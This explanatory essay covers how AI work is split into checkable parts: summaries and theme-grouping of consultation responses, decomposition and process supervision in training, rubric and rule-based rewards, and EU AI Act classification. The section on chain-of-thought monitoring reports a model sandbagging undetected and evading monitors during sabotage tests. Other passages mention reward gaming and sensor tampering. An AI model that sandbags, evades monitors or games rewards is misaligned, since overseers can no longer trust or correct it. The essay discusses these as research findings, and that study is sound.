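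Caseworkers disagree even when they read the same thing, so the office needs to measure how often they disagree without the summary. It could have several pairs of caseworkers decide the same closed cases. In some pairs, both caseworkers would read only the transcript. In the others, one would also read the summary. If the first group of pairs disagrees on 20 per cent of cases and the second on 26 per cent, the extra 6 points are an estimate of how often the summary changes the decision. Some of those changes may be improvements, so experienced reviewers who don't know which caseworker had the summary would have to judge which decision was better.

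The Home Office could also gather evidence more easily by sending each claimant the summary before the decision. It could then count how many claimants asked for a correction and how many corrections concerned something that mattered. Claimants know what they said in the interview, can already obtain the transcript, and are the people most likely to notice what is missing. Because they have an interest in the outcome, a caseworker would have to check each request against the transcript, but that means checking one passage instead of reading 50 pages.

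## What does a model decide when it groups?

When a model groups thousands of documents, it can leave out a whole point of view, which is a bigger omission than a fact missing from the summary of one file. A caseworker who doubts a summary can still open the transcript, but an official with 3,000 letters about a planned road won't reread them all, so she relies on the list of groups, their names and the number of letters in each.

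Grouping usually has five steps.

1. The model reads the items, often in batches, proposes categories and merges similar ones into a shorter list.
2. It gives each category a name and a short description of what belongs there.
3. It reads each item again and assigns it to one or more categories.
4. Ordinary software counts the items in each category.
5. Software or a person ranks the categories and chooses which ones to report, often with a few sample quotations.

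Only the counting is mechanical. In the other steps, the model chooses how many categories to use, what to call them, where to put rare items and whether an item can belong to two categories. The model recommends nothing, so this is still a split design, but its choices affect what the official notices.

### A hundred comments about a playground

Suppose Lind's town opens a playground and receives 100 comments, four of which mention loose bolts on the climbing frame. The model could group them in either of these ways.

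| Broad list | Comments | Narrower list | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 34 | More or newer equipment | 30 |
| | | Loose bolts on the climbing frame | 4 |
| Toilets | 23 | Toilets | 23 |
| Parking | 19 | Parking | 19 |
| Noise | 14 | Noise | 14 |
| Other | 10 | Other | 10 |

Both lists are accurate, but they can lead to different decisions. With the broad list, the report might be "Equipment, 34 comments: residents want more swings and a longer slide". That fairly describes 30 of the 34 comments but omits the loose bolts, so the town may order a slide and leave the bolts loose. With the narrower list, the official sees the defect and can send someone to fix it the same day.

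The defect can also disappear at other steps. If the model calls the category "Maintenance", people may not realise the defect is urgent. If it puts rare items under "Other", that category grows to 14 comments and the bolts are hidden again. If each comment can have only one category, a resident who writes three paragraphs about parking and one line about the bolts is counted only under parking. Allowing two categories solves this, although the counts then add up to more than 100. If the report omits categories below 5 per cent, the official never sees the four comments, even though the model grouped them correctly.

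Adding categories helps only up to a point, because a list of 60 is nearly as hard to use as the comments. *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026), a study of simulated discussions between AI coders, recommends short lists of clearly different categories. The right level of detail depends on what the official has to decide, which the model may not know.

### Starting from the model's list

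People can revise the categories a model suggests, but the suggestions may influence their choices. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) tested this with four policy experts and transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India. Two experts received 22 topics suggested by GPT-4, mostly merged or deleted them, and produced a joint list of 12. The other two worked without help and produced a joint list of 27.

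All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. The model's list covered 15 of them and missed civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, academia, and policing and surveillance. The missing topics covered an average of 6.7 per cent of the material. The experts insisted on keeping policing and surveillance although it covered only 6 per cent. The 15 out of 20 probably overstates how well the model did, because the final list drew partly on topics the model had suggested.

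Next, the experts assigned the 20 topics to paragraphs of four new transcripts. Each expert labelled one transcript with the model's suggestions and another without. Choi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The experts' agreement with the model averaged 0.44 without its suggestions and 0.72 with them, and it was higher with suggestions on all four transcripts.

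This is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Some of the extra agreement may have been improvement, since the suggestions could have helped the experts notice topics they would otherwise have overlooked. The study had no independent correct answers that could be used to separate the two effects. The experts also worked faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96, though these figures exclude one expert who was delayed by interruptions.

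A larger experiment confirmed the anchoring but not the time saved. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 online workers labelled quotations from community conversations in New York and Boston. Those who saw a model's suggestions were no faster, although they had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident, and their labels moved significantly towards the model's. The model also scored significantly higher when the researchers treated these labels as the correct answers. An organisation that tests a grouping tool by having people correct its output can therefore expect an inflated score.

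Both experiments used older models, and models can suggest good categories. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators who didn't know the source preferred a model's categories to those of experienced researchers in 58 of 95 choices. They found the model's concise and specific. But good wording isn't evidence that the list of categories is complete.

### Consult and the British consultations

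The British government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to group the responses. Consult proposes themes for each question, officials revise the list, and Consult then assigns the themes to every response. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the government's page about the tool, reports that Consult was 400 times cheaper than existing methods in initial tests.

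The published evaluations compare the tool's themes with a reviewer's. *Recall* is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool also assigned, and *precision* is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepted. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the reviewer assigns themes A, B and C to a response and the tool assigns A and B, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The evaluations average this score over all responses.

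| Consultation | Tool against reviewer | Reviewer against reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier evaluation |
| Water regulation, England and Wales | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits and employment support | 0.816 | 0.710 |

The Scottish figures come from *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), and the water figures come from a government announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers the benefits consultation, for which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses.

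In the Scottish and benefits evaluations, reviewers saw the tool's themes already ticked and changed those they disagreed with. Anchoring probably raised these scores. The comparison between reviewers doesn't correct for this, because in the benefits evaluation both reviewers started from the tool's answer. If each reviewer makes a few changes that the other doesn't, their answers differ from each other by both sets of changes, but each differs from the tool's by only one set. The tool then seems closer to the reviewers than they are to each other, even if neither would have chosen its themes unprompted.

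This won't necessarily happen, because reviewers might mostly make the same corrections. In a separate test on responses from a campaign website, the tool scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the next phase, it scored about 0.86 against a single reviewer, an increase the Incubator for AI doesn't explain.

### Rare views in the published scores

Consult's reviewers could also label a response "Other" if it contained a theme that wasn't on the list. In the Scottish evaluation, reviewers used this label 793 times and the tool used it 47 times. Reviewers sometimes used it by mistake or to record a negative opinion. But they later found that most of the missing themes had been in the tool's original long list and had disappeared when it was shortened.

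The reviewers concluded that they should have trusted the original list more. But they also made a useful change. They knew which decisions the analysis had to inform, so they split a theme about all protected characteristics (such as age, disability and race) into a separate theme for each.

In the benefits evaluation, reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5 per cent of responses, or about 3,200 of the 70,738 they checked in the main phase. The Incubator for AI reasonably concludes that the list missed no common themes. It also found that correcting the tool's answers moved each theme by only half a place in the rankings on average. However, that test left out themes below 5 per cent, so it would not have counted a view as rare as the loose bolts.

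Such a view may not reach the final report either. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which used Consult for its *Final Summary of Responses*, lists the top five themes for one question with 361 answers, and the fifth theme appears in 9 per cent of those answers. Policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups separately, so an unusual point from an organisation had a better chance of reaching the report than one from a member of the public.

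Grouping by hand can also miss rare views, because analysts usually build their list of themes from a sample, while Consult uses every available response. A tool that misses some rare views may still find more of them than analysts who read 200 of 5,000 letters.

### When reviewers don't see the tool's answer

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) shows how much the method of testing can matter. The department tested its own tool against themes people had produced independently and against themes people had edited after seeing the tool's version.

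| | Independent human answers | Edited tool answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of human themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 for assigning themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The two tests used different sets of questions, and the department improved the tool along the way, so anchoring doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, the lower figures are the better guide to whether the tool alone would reach the same answers as people.

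The department reports that the tool agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. That holds for the independent answers from online workers, but not for a question that two of the department's researchers had coded independently. The researchers reached a kappa of 0.77 with each other, while the tool reached only 0.60.

The tool also assigned more themes than people did. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found the same with another model. Nine of that model's ten most frequent categories matched a human annotator's, but its counts were systematically higher. An official can therefore trust the order of common themes more than the exact numbers.

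To protect rare views, the department's tool keeps a separate list of "golden insights", points that only a few people raise but that may matter for policy. The tool had found 90 per cent of those on the final list, but reviewers had made that list by editing the tool's own proposals, so any point that both the tool and the reviewers missed wouldn't lower the score. The lists can also be long, with an average of 64 golden insights per question on driving test bookings, so someone still has to pick out the urgent ones.

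### What does 95 per cent accuracy mean?

*Cluster Faster* (2025) describes a prototype from Singapore in which users write the categories themselves. The tool sorts a random sample, and the users correct the results. It then sorts the remaining items one at a time, while software does the counting. Adding short descriptions to the categories cut the variation between runs from 6 to 1 per cent.

The developers tested the tool on about 600 pieces of feedback that people had already sorted. It matched the earlier sorting for 68 per cent of items without human input and about 90 per cent with it. The second figure rose to about 95 per cent after the developers corrected for human error, so they counted about half of the remaining mismatches in the tool's favour. They don't say who judged these cases or whether that person knew which answer was the tool's. If they rechecked only the mismatches,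 they could find human errors that had lowered the score but not cases where the tool and the people had made the same error, which had raised it.

The test covers one dataset and measures only how items were assigned, since users had supplied the categories. Overall accuracy also gives little information about rare groups. A tool that misplaced all four comments about the bolts and sorted the other 96 correctly would be 96 per cent accurate.

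### What a reviewer can check

The town can run the tool twice and compare the results. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) builds such a stability test into its method, along with a comparison with expert judgement. The town should compare each category separately. Suppose both runs put four comments under loose bolts, but only two are the same. The runs agree on this category for 96 of the 100 comments, which looks excellent. Kappa corrects the observed agreement *o* for the agreement *e* expected by chance:

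κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Here the agreement expected by chance, *e*, is 0.04² + 0.96², or 0.923, so kappa is only 0.48. Both runs may also group the bolts under "Equipment", which would hide them, and comparing the runs would not reveal this.

Reading a sample from each category can reveal this. If the official reads three random comments from the 34 under "Equipment", she has a 32 per cent chance of seeing at least one about the bolts, and if she reads ten, the chance is 77 per cent. The Scottish reviewers asked for the same change, from three examples per theme to ten. Random examples are better for this purpose than representative ones, because a representative comment about equipment will probably be about swings. She should also sample outside a category to find items that belong in it.

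Reading a random sample of a large collection is much less useful for finding rare views than common ones. The Department for Transport calculates that reading 120 of 5,000 responses gives about 95 per cent confidence of seeing all 15 main themes, if each theme appears in at least 5 per cent of responses. But if only five people report a defect, a sample of 120 has about an 11 per cent chance of including any of them. An official would have to read about 2,250 responses for a 95 per cent chance.

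A targeted search takes less reading. The tool can have an "Other" or "Undecidable" label, and someone can read everything that receives it, though Consult's 47 uses show that a model may rarely choose such a label. The town can also compare the final list with the longer one from before merging, and search all comments for words such as "loose", "broken" and "hurt". It can also have the model answer a separate question about every comment, such as whether it reports a danger, and send every comment that gets a "yes" to an engineer, however few there are.

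## Does splitting a judgement help to train and supervise models?

The people who train models often have to judge work that they can't check in full. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several answers, a person or a program gives each one a score, called the *reward*, and software adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores have to separate good answers from bad ones, which is easy for a finished game of chess but hard for a summary of a novel that the judge hasn't read. If people give high scores to answers that only look good, training makes the model write more of them.

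Some researchers have therefore applied decomposition to judging a model's work. They divided the work into steps small enough for a person to check, and trained models on those steps.

### Answering questions with copies of the model

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification*. A person breaks a question that is too big to answer alone into sub-questions, gives them to copies of the model, and combines the replies. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself. At first the copies reply at random, so the person can answer only easy questions, and the model learns to answer those. With the model's help, the person can then answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns in turn, and so on.

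Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. The sub-questions cover how useful each design is, what it costs and what could go wrong. The person still has to decide which risks are acceptable, and the researchers hope the model will learn such value judgements along with the facts.

The tests covered only five puzzles with known answers, and a hand-written program took the person's place. In one puzzle, a table gives the next number for each of 64 numbers, and the question might be where you end up after 20 steps. The program splits this into two questions, first where 10 steps lead and then where 10 more lead from there. The model learned all five puzzles almost as fast as one trained directly on the right answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Its training used 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the question-splitting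 program per puzzle, while direct training used tens of millions of right answers.

As Christiano and colleagues say, these experiments don't show whether people can split real tasks. The finished model also answers directly and may not follow the steps used to train it. A town that used such a model to decide Lind's claim would have an end-to-end design, with no fields to inspect.

### Summaries of summaries

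*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) tested a related idea on a real task at OpenAI. The model, a version of GPT-3, could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, but the novels it was trained on averaged more than 100,000 words. Software cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each one. The software then joined the summaries for the model to summarise again, and these steps were repeated until one summary of the whole book remained.

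People compared pairs of summaries at each level, looking only at the text the model had received. At the higher levels, that text was itself a set of summaries, so nobody had to read the whole book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting a judgement of a whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15 per cent scored 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people, and they often read like lists of events. Ratings for whole books were lower than ratings at any single level, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final summary.

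The division did make mistakes easier to trace, because anyone who doubted a statement about the book could follow it back through the summaries to the original passage. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so length is no longer a reason to divide the task, but a person who hasn't read the novel still can't judge the summary.

### Process and outcomes

*The spectrum* (2022), by the machine learning lab Ought, turned this approach into a general argument. It distinguishes supervising *outcomes*, which means adjusting a system according to its results, from supervising *process*, which means judging whether each step is the right thing to do. Engineers relied on process for the James Webb Space Telescope. They had no earlier launches of it to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

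Supervising process requires people to break a long task into short ones that each make sense alone, an idea called *factored cognition*. Ought gives the example of someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. The steps are to search for studies, check whether each one had participants similar to that person and was a randomised trial with little risk of bias, discard those that fail, and summarise the rest. Ought built a research assistant called Elicit on this idea.

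Ought gives two reasons for supervising process. The first is that for some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, the outcomes arrive too late to train on. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, says developers lack a clear measure of success for open-ended questions such as "Should I get this medical procedure?" The second reason is that a capable system may score well without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the sensors that measure its results.

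Ought admits that training the whole system at once will almost always do better on any single measure. That is how systems for vision and language came to replace earlier ones built from separate parts, and Ought expected strong pressure on developers to do the same elsewhere. The idea of supervising each step has nevertheless survived. According to an update to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, people now also call it MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system trains only on approval of its next step, while the person who approves the step thinks further ahead.

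### Sub-questions in separate calls

Many models write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A supervisor can check the process by reading it, but only if the working is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what actually led to the answer.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether sub-questions make a model's reasoning more faithful. One example question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons freely and then answers. With sub-questions in one call, it writes "When was the band The Shins formed?", answers 1996, does the same for Paramore (2004), and concludes that the answer is yes. With sub-questions in separate calls, the software sends the model each sub-question on its own, and a final call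 combines the replies.

Suppose the user adds that he thinks the answer is no. In a single call, his remark is in the prompt while the model works out the dates. A separate call contains only the question about The Shins, so the remark can't influence that date, though it can still influence the calls that split the question and combine the replies.

The researchers used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections and one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

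| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one call | Sub-questions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after someone planted a mistake in the working | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Separate calls were 4.2 points less accurate than a chain of thought. When the model saw worked examples but wrote no working, it got 79.7 per cent right, so separate calls kept only about a third of the accuracy gained from reasoning.

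If a planted mistake leaves the answer unchanged, the model probably wasn't relying on that part of its working. Both kinds of sub-question did better on this measure. But the same figures also measure how often mistakes carry through to the answer, as Santos's test with false VAT records did. Steps that determine the answer are worth checking, but a mistake in one of them is also more likely to make the answer wrong if nobody catches it.

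The methods rank differently when the model is given wrong suggestions. Answering sub-questions in one call did worse than a plain chain of thought, so the benefit probably came from separating the sub-questions, not from the question-and-answer format. In another test, the right answer to every worked example was "A", which could bias the model towards choosing "A" again. All three methods were about equally resistant to this bias. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also note that nobody could observe the model's real reasoning, so all these measures are indirect.

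### When the working is harder to monitor

The question became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

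These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Overall, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and OpenAI found no sign of secret messages inside ordinary text. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design in which text passes through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the computation can happen before the model writes anything. They were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

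Separate calls might help here because they limit what the model can see, regardless of what it writes. A call that receives only the question about The Shins has little information it could use to steer the final answer, and a person can look up the date. But the computation inside each call is as hidden as before, and the call that combines the replies receives the whole question. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested how an older model responded to a user's stray remark, which is very different from a model following an instruction to evade its monitors. We can't infer from their results how well the method would work on Astra.

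### Small verdicts and a formula

Developers also split judgements when they calculate rewards. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI to teach a chatbot which requests to refuse and how. Usually, people rate replies and developers train a *reward model* to predict those ratings. But raters can misapply vague instructions. When they ranked replies to users who mentioned self-harm, some preferred replies with an American hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries.

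In the new method, a grading model judges short statements about each reply, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "uses judgmental language". For each statement it gives a probability *φ* that the statement is true. A formula adds these, with weights, to the score from a reward model that covers only helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*φ*ₙ.

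This resembles a split design, since a model reads the reply and a formula sets the reward. The researchers generated replies of known quality, from a perfect refusal to one with forbidden content. They then used software to find weights that ranked these replies correctly, instead of choosing them by hand. For each pair of replies, the software added a penalty unless the formula scored the better one at least one point higher. Each type of request had only about 20 weights, and fitting them took a couple of minutes on a laptop.

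Members of the research team then judged replies from three chatbots without knowing which was which.

| Training | Replies free of forbidden content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules did best on F1, which here weights the two rates equally. But a company that considers one dangerous reply much worse than several needless refusals might prefer the chatbot trained on human ratings.

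The comparison with human ratings also depends on how the researchers collected them. Their first chatbot refused every safe request in the test, because only a third of the safe requests in the data included a refusal marked as bad. They added more such refusals by hand and retrained it. Better data might have narrowed the gap further. Still, rules have an advantage here, because they penalise a needless refusal directly, however rarely one appears in the examples.

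The method depends on a good grader. The largest grading model judged 93.6 per cent of the statements correctly, and the smallest 43.8 per cent. The researchers labelled 518 replies by hand to tune and check the grader's instructions, so people still supervised the statements even though they no longer rated the replies used in training.

### A formula or a model to weigh the parts?

Refusals suit this method because the same statements apply to many replies. For open-ended questions, developers can write a separate checklist, or *rubric*, for each one. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models write rubrics of 7 to 20 items for questions in medicine and science, then used the rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

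Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the first, a judge model marks each item as met or not met, and a formula divides the weight of the items met by the total weight. In the second, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The second method gave the strongest results overall. They found that the formula offers more control and is easier to interpret, but "can be brittle", and they leave the choice to developers.

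That isn't quite a fair test of formulas in general. The researchers set the weights by hand, while Mu and colleagues fitted theirs to examples. The formula also received only a yes or no for each item, so a thorough explanation counted the same as a barely adequate one.

Rubrics helped even when a model did the weighing. The scores below are from a test of the trained models on 1,000 medical conversations, with criteria written by doctors. A *reference answer* is a good answer to the question, written by an expert or a stronger model.

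| | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives a mark without a rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Judge gives a mark with a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

A rubric raised the score by about as much as a reference answer did, and using both raised it further. Part of the gain may have arisen because the test also uses rubrics. But models trained this way also scored up to 7 per cent higher, in relative terms, on multiple-choice science questions than models trained with a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer.

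These results support stating the criteria separately, but not taking the final mark away from a model. The exact weights may not matter much when a model does the weighing. In another test, removing the labels that marked items as essential or optional didn't lower the score (38.8 per cent without them, 37.2 with them), but keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9 per cent.

### How a weak answer collects points

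*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) looks more closely at the formula. It describes a problem it calls compensation, in which an answer that misses a critical item can make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones.

One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions shows how this could happen. A patient with dangerously acidic blood needs sodium bicarbonate. The standard calculation gives 780 units, but the safe starting dose is about 150. The rubric has two essential items (the calculation and the safe dose), three important items, one optional item and one about avoiding a common mistake. With the experiment's weights, the items total 5.3 points.

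Suppose one answer explains everything well but recommends the wrong starting dose. It loses 1 point and scores 4.3 out of 5.3, or 81 per cent. A second answer that gives only the correct calculation and the safe dose scores 2 points, or 38 per cent. Training on this reward would favour the first answer, even though its dose could harm the patient.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares ways of combining the same criteria. One way is to group items so that an answer must meet all of them to earn any of the points. If the calculation and the dose formed one item worth 2 points, the dangerous answer would fall to 62 per cent but would still be well ahead. Only a rule that gives no reward without the safe dose would put it last. Lind's scheme works this way, since low savings can't make up for an income over the limit.

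*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) distinguishes the weight of each item from the way the formula converts a verdict into points. Some systems use the judge's probability that the answer meets the item. When the judge is confident, this probability is nearly 0 or nearly 1, so it provides little more information than a yes or no. The paper proposes limiting only the scores above the typical high or below the typical low among the answers being compared, which preserves the differences in between. According to the paper, rubrics are also less prone than a single overall score to *over-optimisation*, in which training raises the reward without improving the answers. This can be true even though compensation remains a problem.

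### Judgements that may not divide

The main objection is that some judgements don't divide into parts that a person can check separately. Wu and colleagues give an example from a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* where a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model was given only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Someone who checked the summary against the same passage might well have accepted it.

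A theme can also be spread so thinly that no single part reveals it, like the clues to the missing name in Xu and colleagues' scripts. If resentment between two characters builds up through small remarks, each remark may be too minor to include in a chapter summary.

In other cases each step is correct by itself, but the steps don't fit together. Suppose one step calculates Lind's income before tax, and the next compares it with a limit on income after tax. A checker can find the fault only by comparing what "income" means in the two steps. A piece of work with 20 steps has 190 pairs to compare and 1,140 groups of three, so nobody can check every combination.

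Christiano and colleagues reply that dividing the work only has to help a little, even if the division is inefficient or incomplete, because a team that does 10 per cent better than a single copy of the model still gives that copy something to learn from. Organisations of people often outperform individuals, and copies of a model have no office politics. This is a good answer to the worry that dividing the work is wasteful, but it is weaker against hidden faults, because if the person who combines the parts misses a fault, the model learns from the faulty answer.

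Developers can also give each step more context. Wu and colleagues included earlier summaries with each new passage, and suggested that a model could learn where to divide a book, rather than software cutting it at fixed lengths. They doubted this would solve the problem of faint themes.

Another reply is to split only the parts of a judgement that can be separated well. Mu and colleagues accept that rules for a good essay are hard to write, so they suggest using rules for clear requirements, such as avoiding slang, and leaving overall coherence to a reward model trained on human preferences. Letting a judge weigh a whole rubric is a similar compromise, because the judge sees the entire answer. Both approaches leave part of the judgement to a model whose reasons nobody can fully check.

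Ought's argument suggests that checking the parts may still be better than the alternative. People who can't judge a thirty-year policy from its parts can't reliably judge it as a whole either, and its results won't arrive in time to help. For shorter tasks, developers can find out how much the checks on the parts missed by paying some people to judge the whole, as Wu and colleagues did with 40 books.

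## When does the law treat preparation as a decision?

A court or regulator can treat a model's work as part of the decision, or as the decision itself, even if the office using the model calls that work preparation. The two laws that matter most in the European Union are the AI Act of 2024, which places duties on organisations that make or use certain systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives rights to the people whose data an organisation processes.

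The AI Act classifies some systems as *high-risk*. Many of them fall under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, public benefits, asylum and the courts. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to read the list. It includes evaluating whether a person is eligible for essential public benefits, such as housing benefit, so it would cover a system that evaluates Lind's claim.

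High-risk systems are legal but carry extra duties. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the *provider*, usually the developer, must manage the system's risks, document the system in detail, declare that it meets the requirements and register it. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses it, must inform the people concerned and assign competent staff to oversee it. An office that uses a general-purpose model for a high-risk purpose can become a provider itself. Lind's town might take on a provider's duties just by writing a prompt that makes a commercial chatbot assess claims.

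### Four exceptions and one exclusion

Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a system with a listed use escapes the high-risk category if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by making a letter clearer.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher's unusual grades. It must not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
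- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching a file.

Lawmakers exempted these tasks because they normally don't *materially influence* the outcome of a decision. A system materially influences the outcome if it affects the substance of the decision and so its outcome, whether a person or a machine decides.

The exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people. *Profiling* is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, reliability or economic situation. Predicting from Lind's file whether she is hiding income evaluates her, while copying "1,850" from her payslip doesn't. Working out her household size is harder to classify, because the Commission writes that an evaluation always involves some prediction, assessment or judgement, and it takes some judgement to work out whether her son lives with her.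 It is unclear from the draft whether so small a judgement is enough to count as evaluation.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exception. They must document their reasons and enter the system in an EU database. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that lawmakers kept this registration duty in 2026 but reduced the information it requires. An authority can overrule a provider's classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the duties.

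The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. According to the Commission, systems intended for public authorities that were in use before August 2026 have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the postponement's effect on public authorities as unclear.

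### The Commission's narrow reading

The Commission's guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, are still a draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

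The Commission reads the four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. In its view, a preparatory task comes before the assessment and gives the person who decides only general or supplementary information. A system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case does more than prepare, so it can't use the exception for preparation. For example, a system that recommends whether to grant someone unemployment benefit is high-risk, even though a case handler makes the decision.

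The draft's examples for extracting, summarising and sorting are more generous.

| Task | Exempt | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting | Putting information from CVs into a searchable database | Producing profiles of applicants' competence that affect who gets shortlisted |
| Answering questions | Telling a case handler an applicant's age | Answering legal questions about that applicant's eligibility |
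| Summarising | Producing a neutral summary of an asylum interview | Adding things the applicant didn't mention, judging credibility or linking the statements to the law |
| Comparing | Highlighting word-for-word differences between two statements | Labelling the differences as doubts about credibility |
| Sorting | Filing visa documents in fixed folders | Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" |

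The preamble to the Act gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. Extracting Lind's income fits that description well. Extracting her household size fits less well, because a model that reports "1" has already interpreted what the scheme means by a household. The town would take less legal risk if it asked where her son sleeps on weekdays and at weekends, and left the count to a caseworker.

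The word "neutral" is also difficult, because a summary can favour one outcome by leaving something out. But the classification depends on the *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The draft sets no maximum rate of omissions for an exempt summariser. A provider could therefore design its product to be neutral, describe it that way and qualify for the exception, even if the product sometimes leaves out the fact that decides a claim.

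The examples for courts suggest a stricter view of summaries. A system that only transcribes hearings is not high-risk, but the Commission warns that it could become high-risk if it also summarises or selects the key arguments for a judge. Any short summary of an asylum interview also involves selecting what to include. The final guidelines would be more useful if they explained how much selection a neutral summary may involve.

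### What changes when a person reads the file?

The Commission says a system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, although many offices assume otherwise. Human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so a listed use stays listed. Human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, and a provider can't avoid those duties by requiring somebody to check the output.

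Human involvement can still help show that a task is only preparatory. In one example, a system summarises medical reports, and a case handler uses the summaries to decide claims for healthcare benefits. The Commission considers the system exempt, partly because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. In another example, a model summarises a conversation between a case handler and an applicant. The model is exempt as long as the case handler was present and can check the summary.

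These conditions make sense, but they limit how much time an office can save. If staff stop opening the medical reports, the office loses one of the facts that justified the exemption. Critics raised the same difficulty about the British asylum tools, which are outside the EU's rules.

### Exempt parts in a high-risk system

Suppose a supplier splits a system that decides benefit claims into one module that reads files, another that sorts facts and a third that compares them with the scheme. Each module might look procedural by itself, so the Commission assesses such a *split architecture* as a whole to prevent suppliers from avoiding the rules this way. If the combined outputs materially influence decisions about individuals, the exemptions for the separate modules no longer apply.

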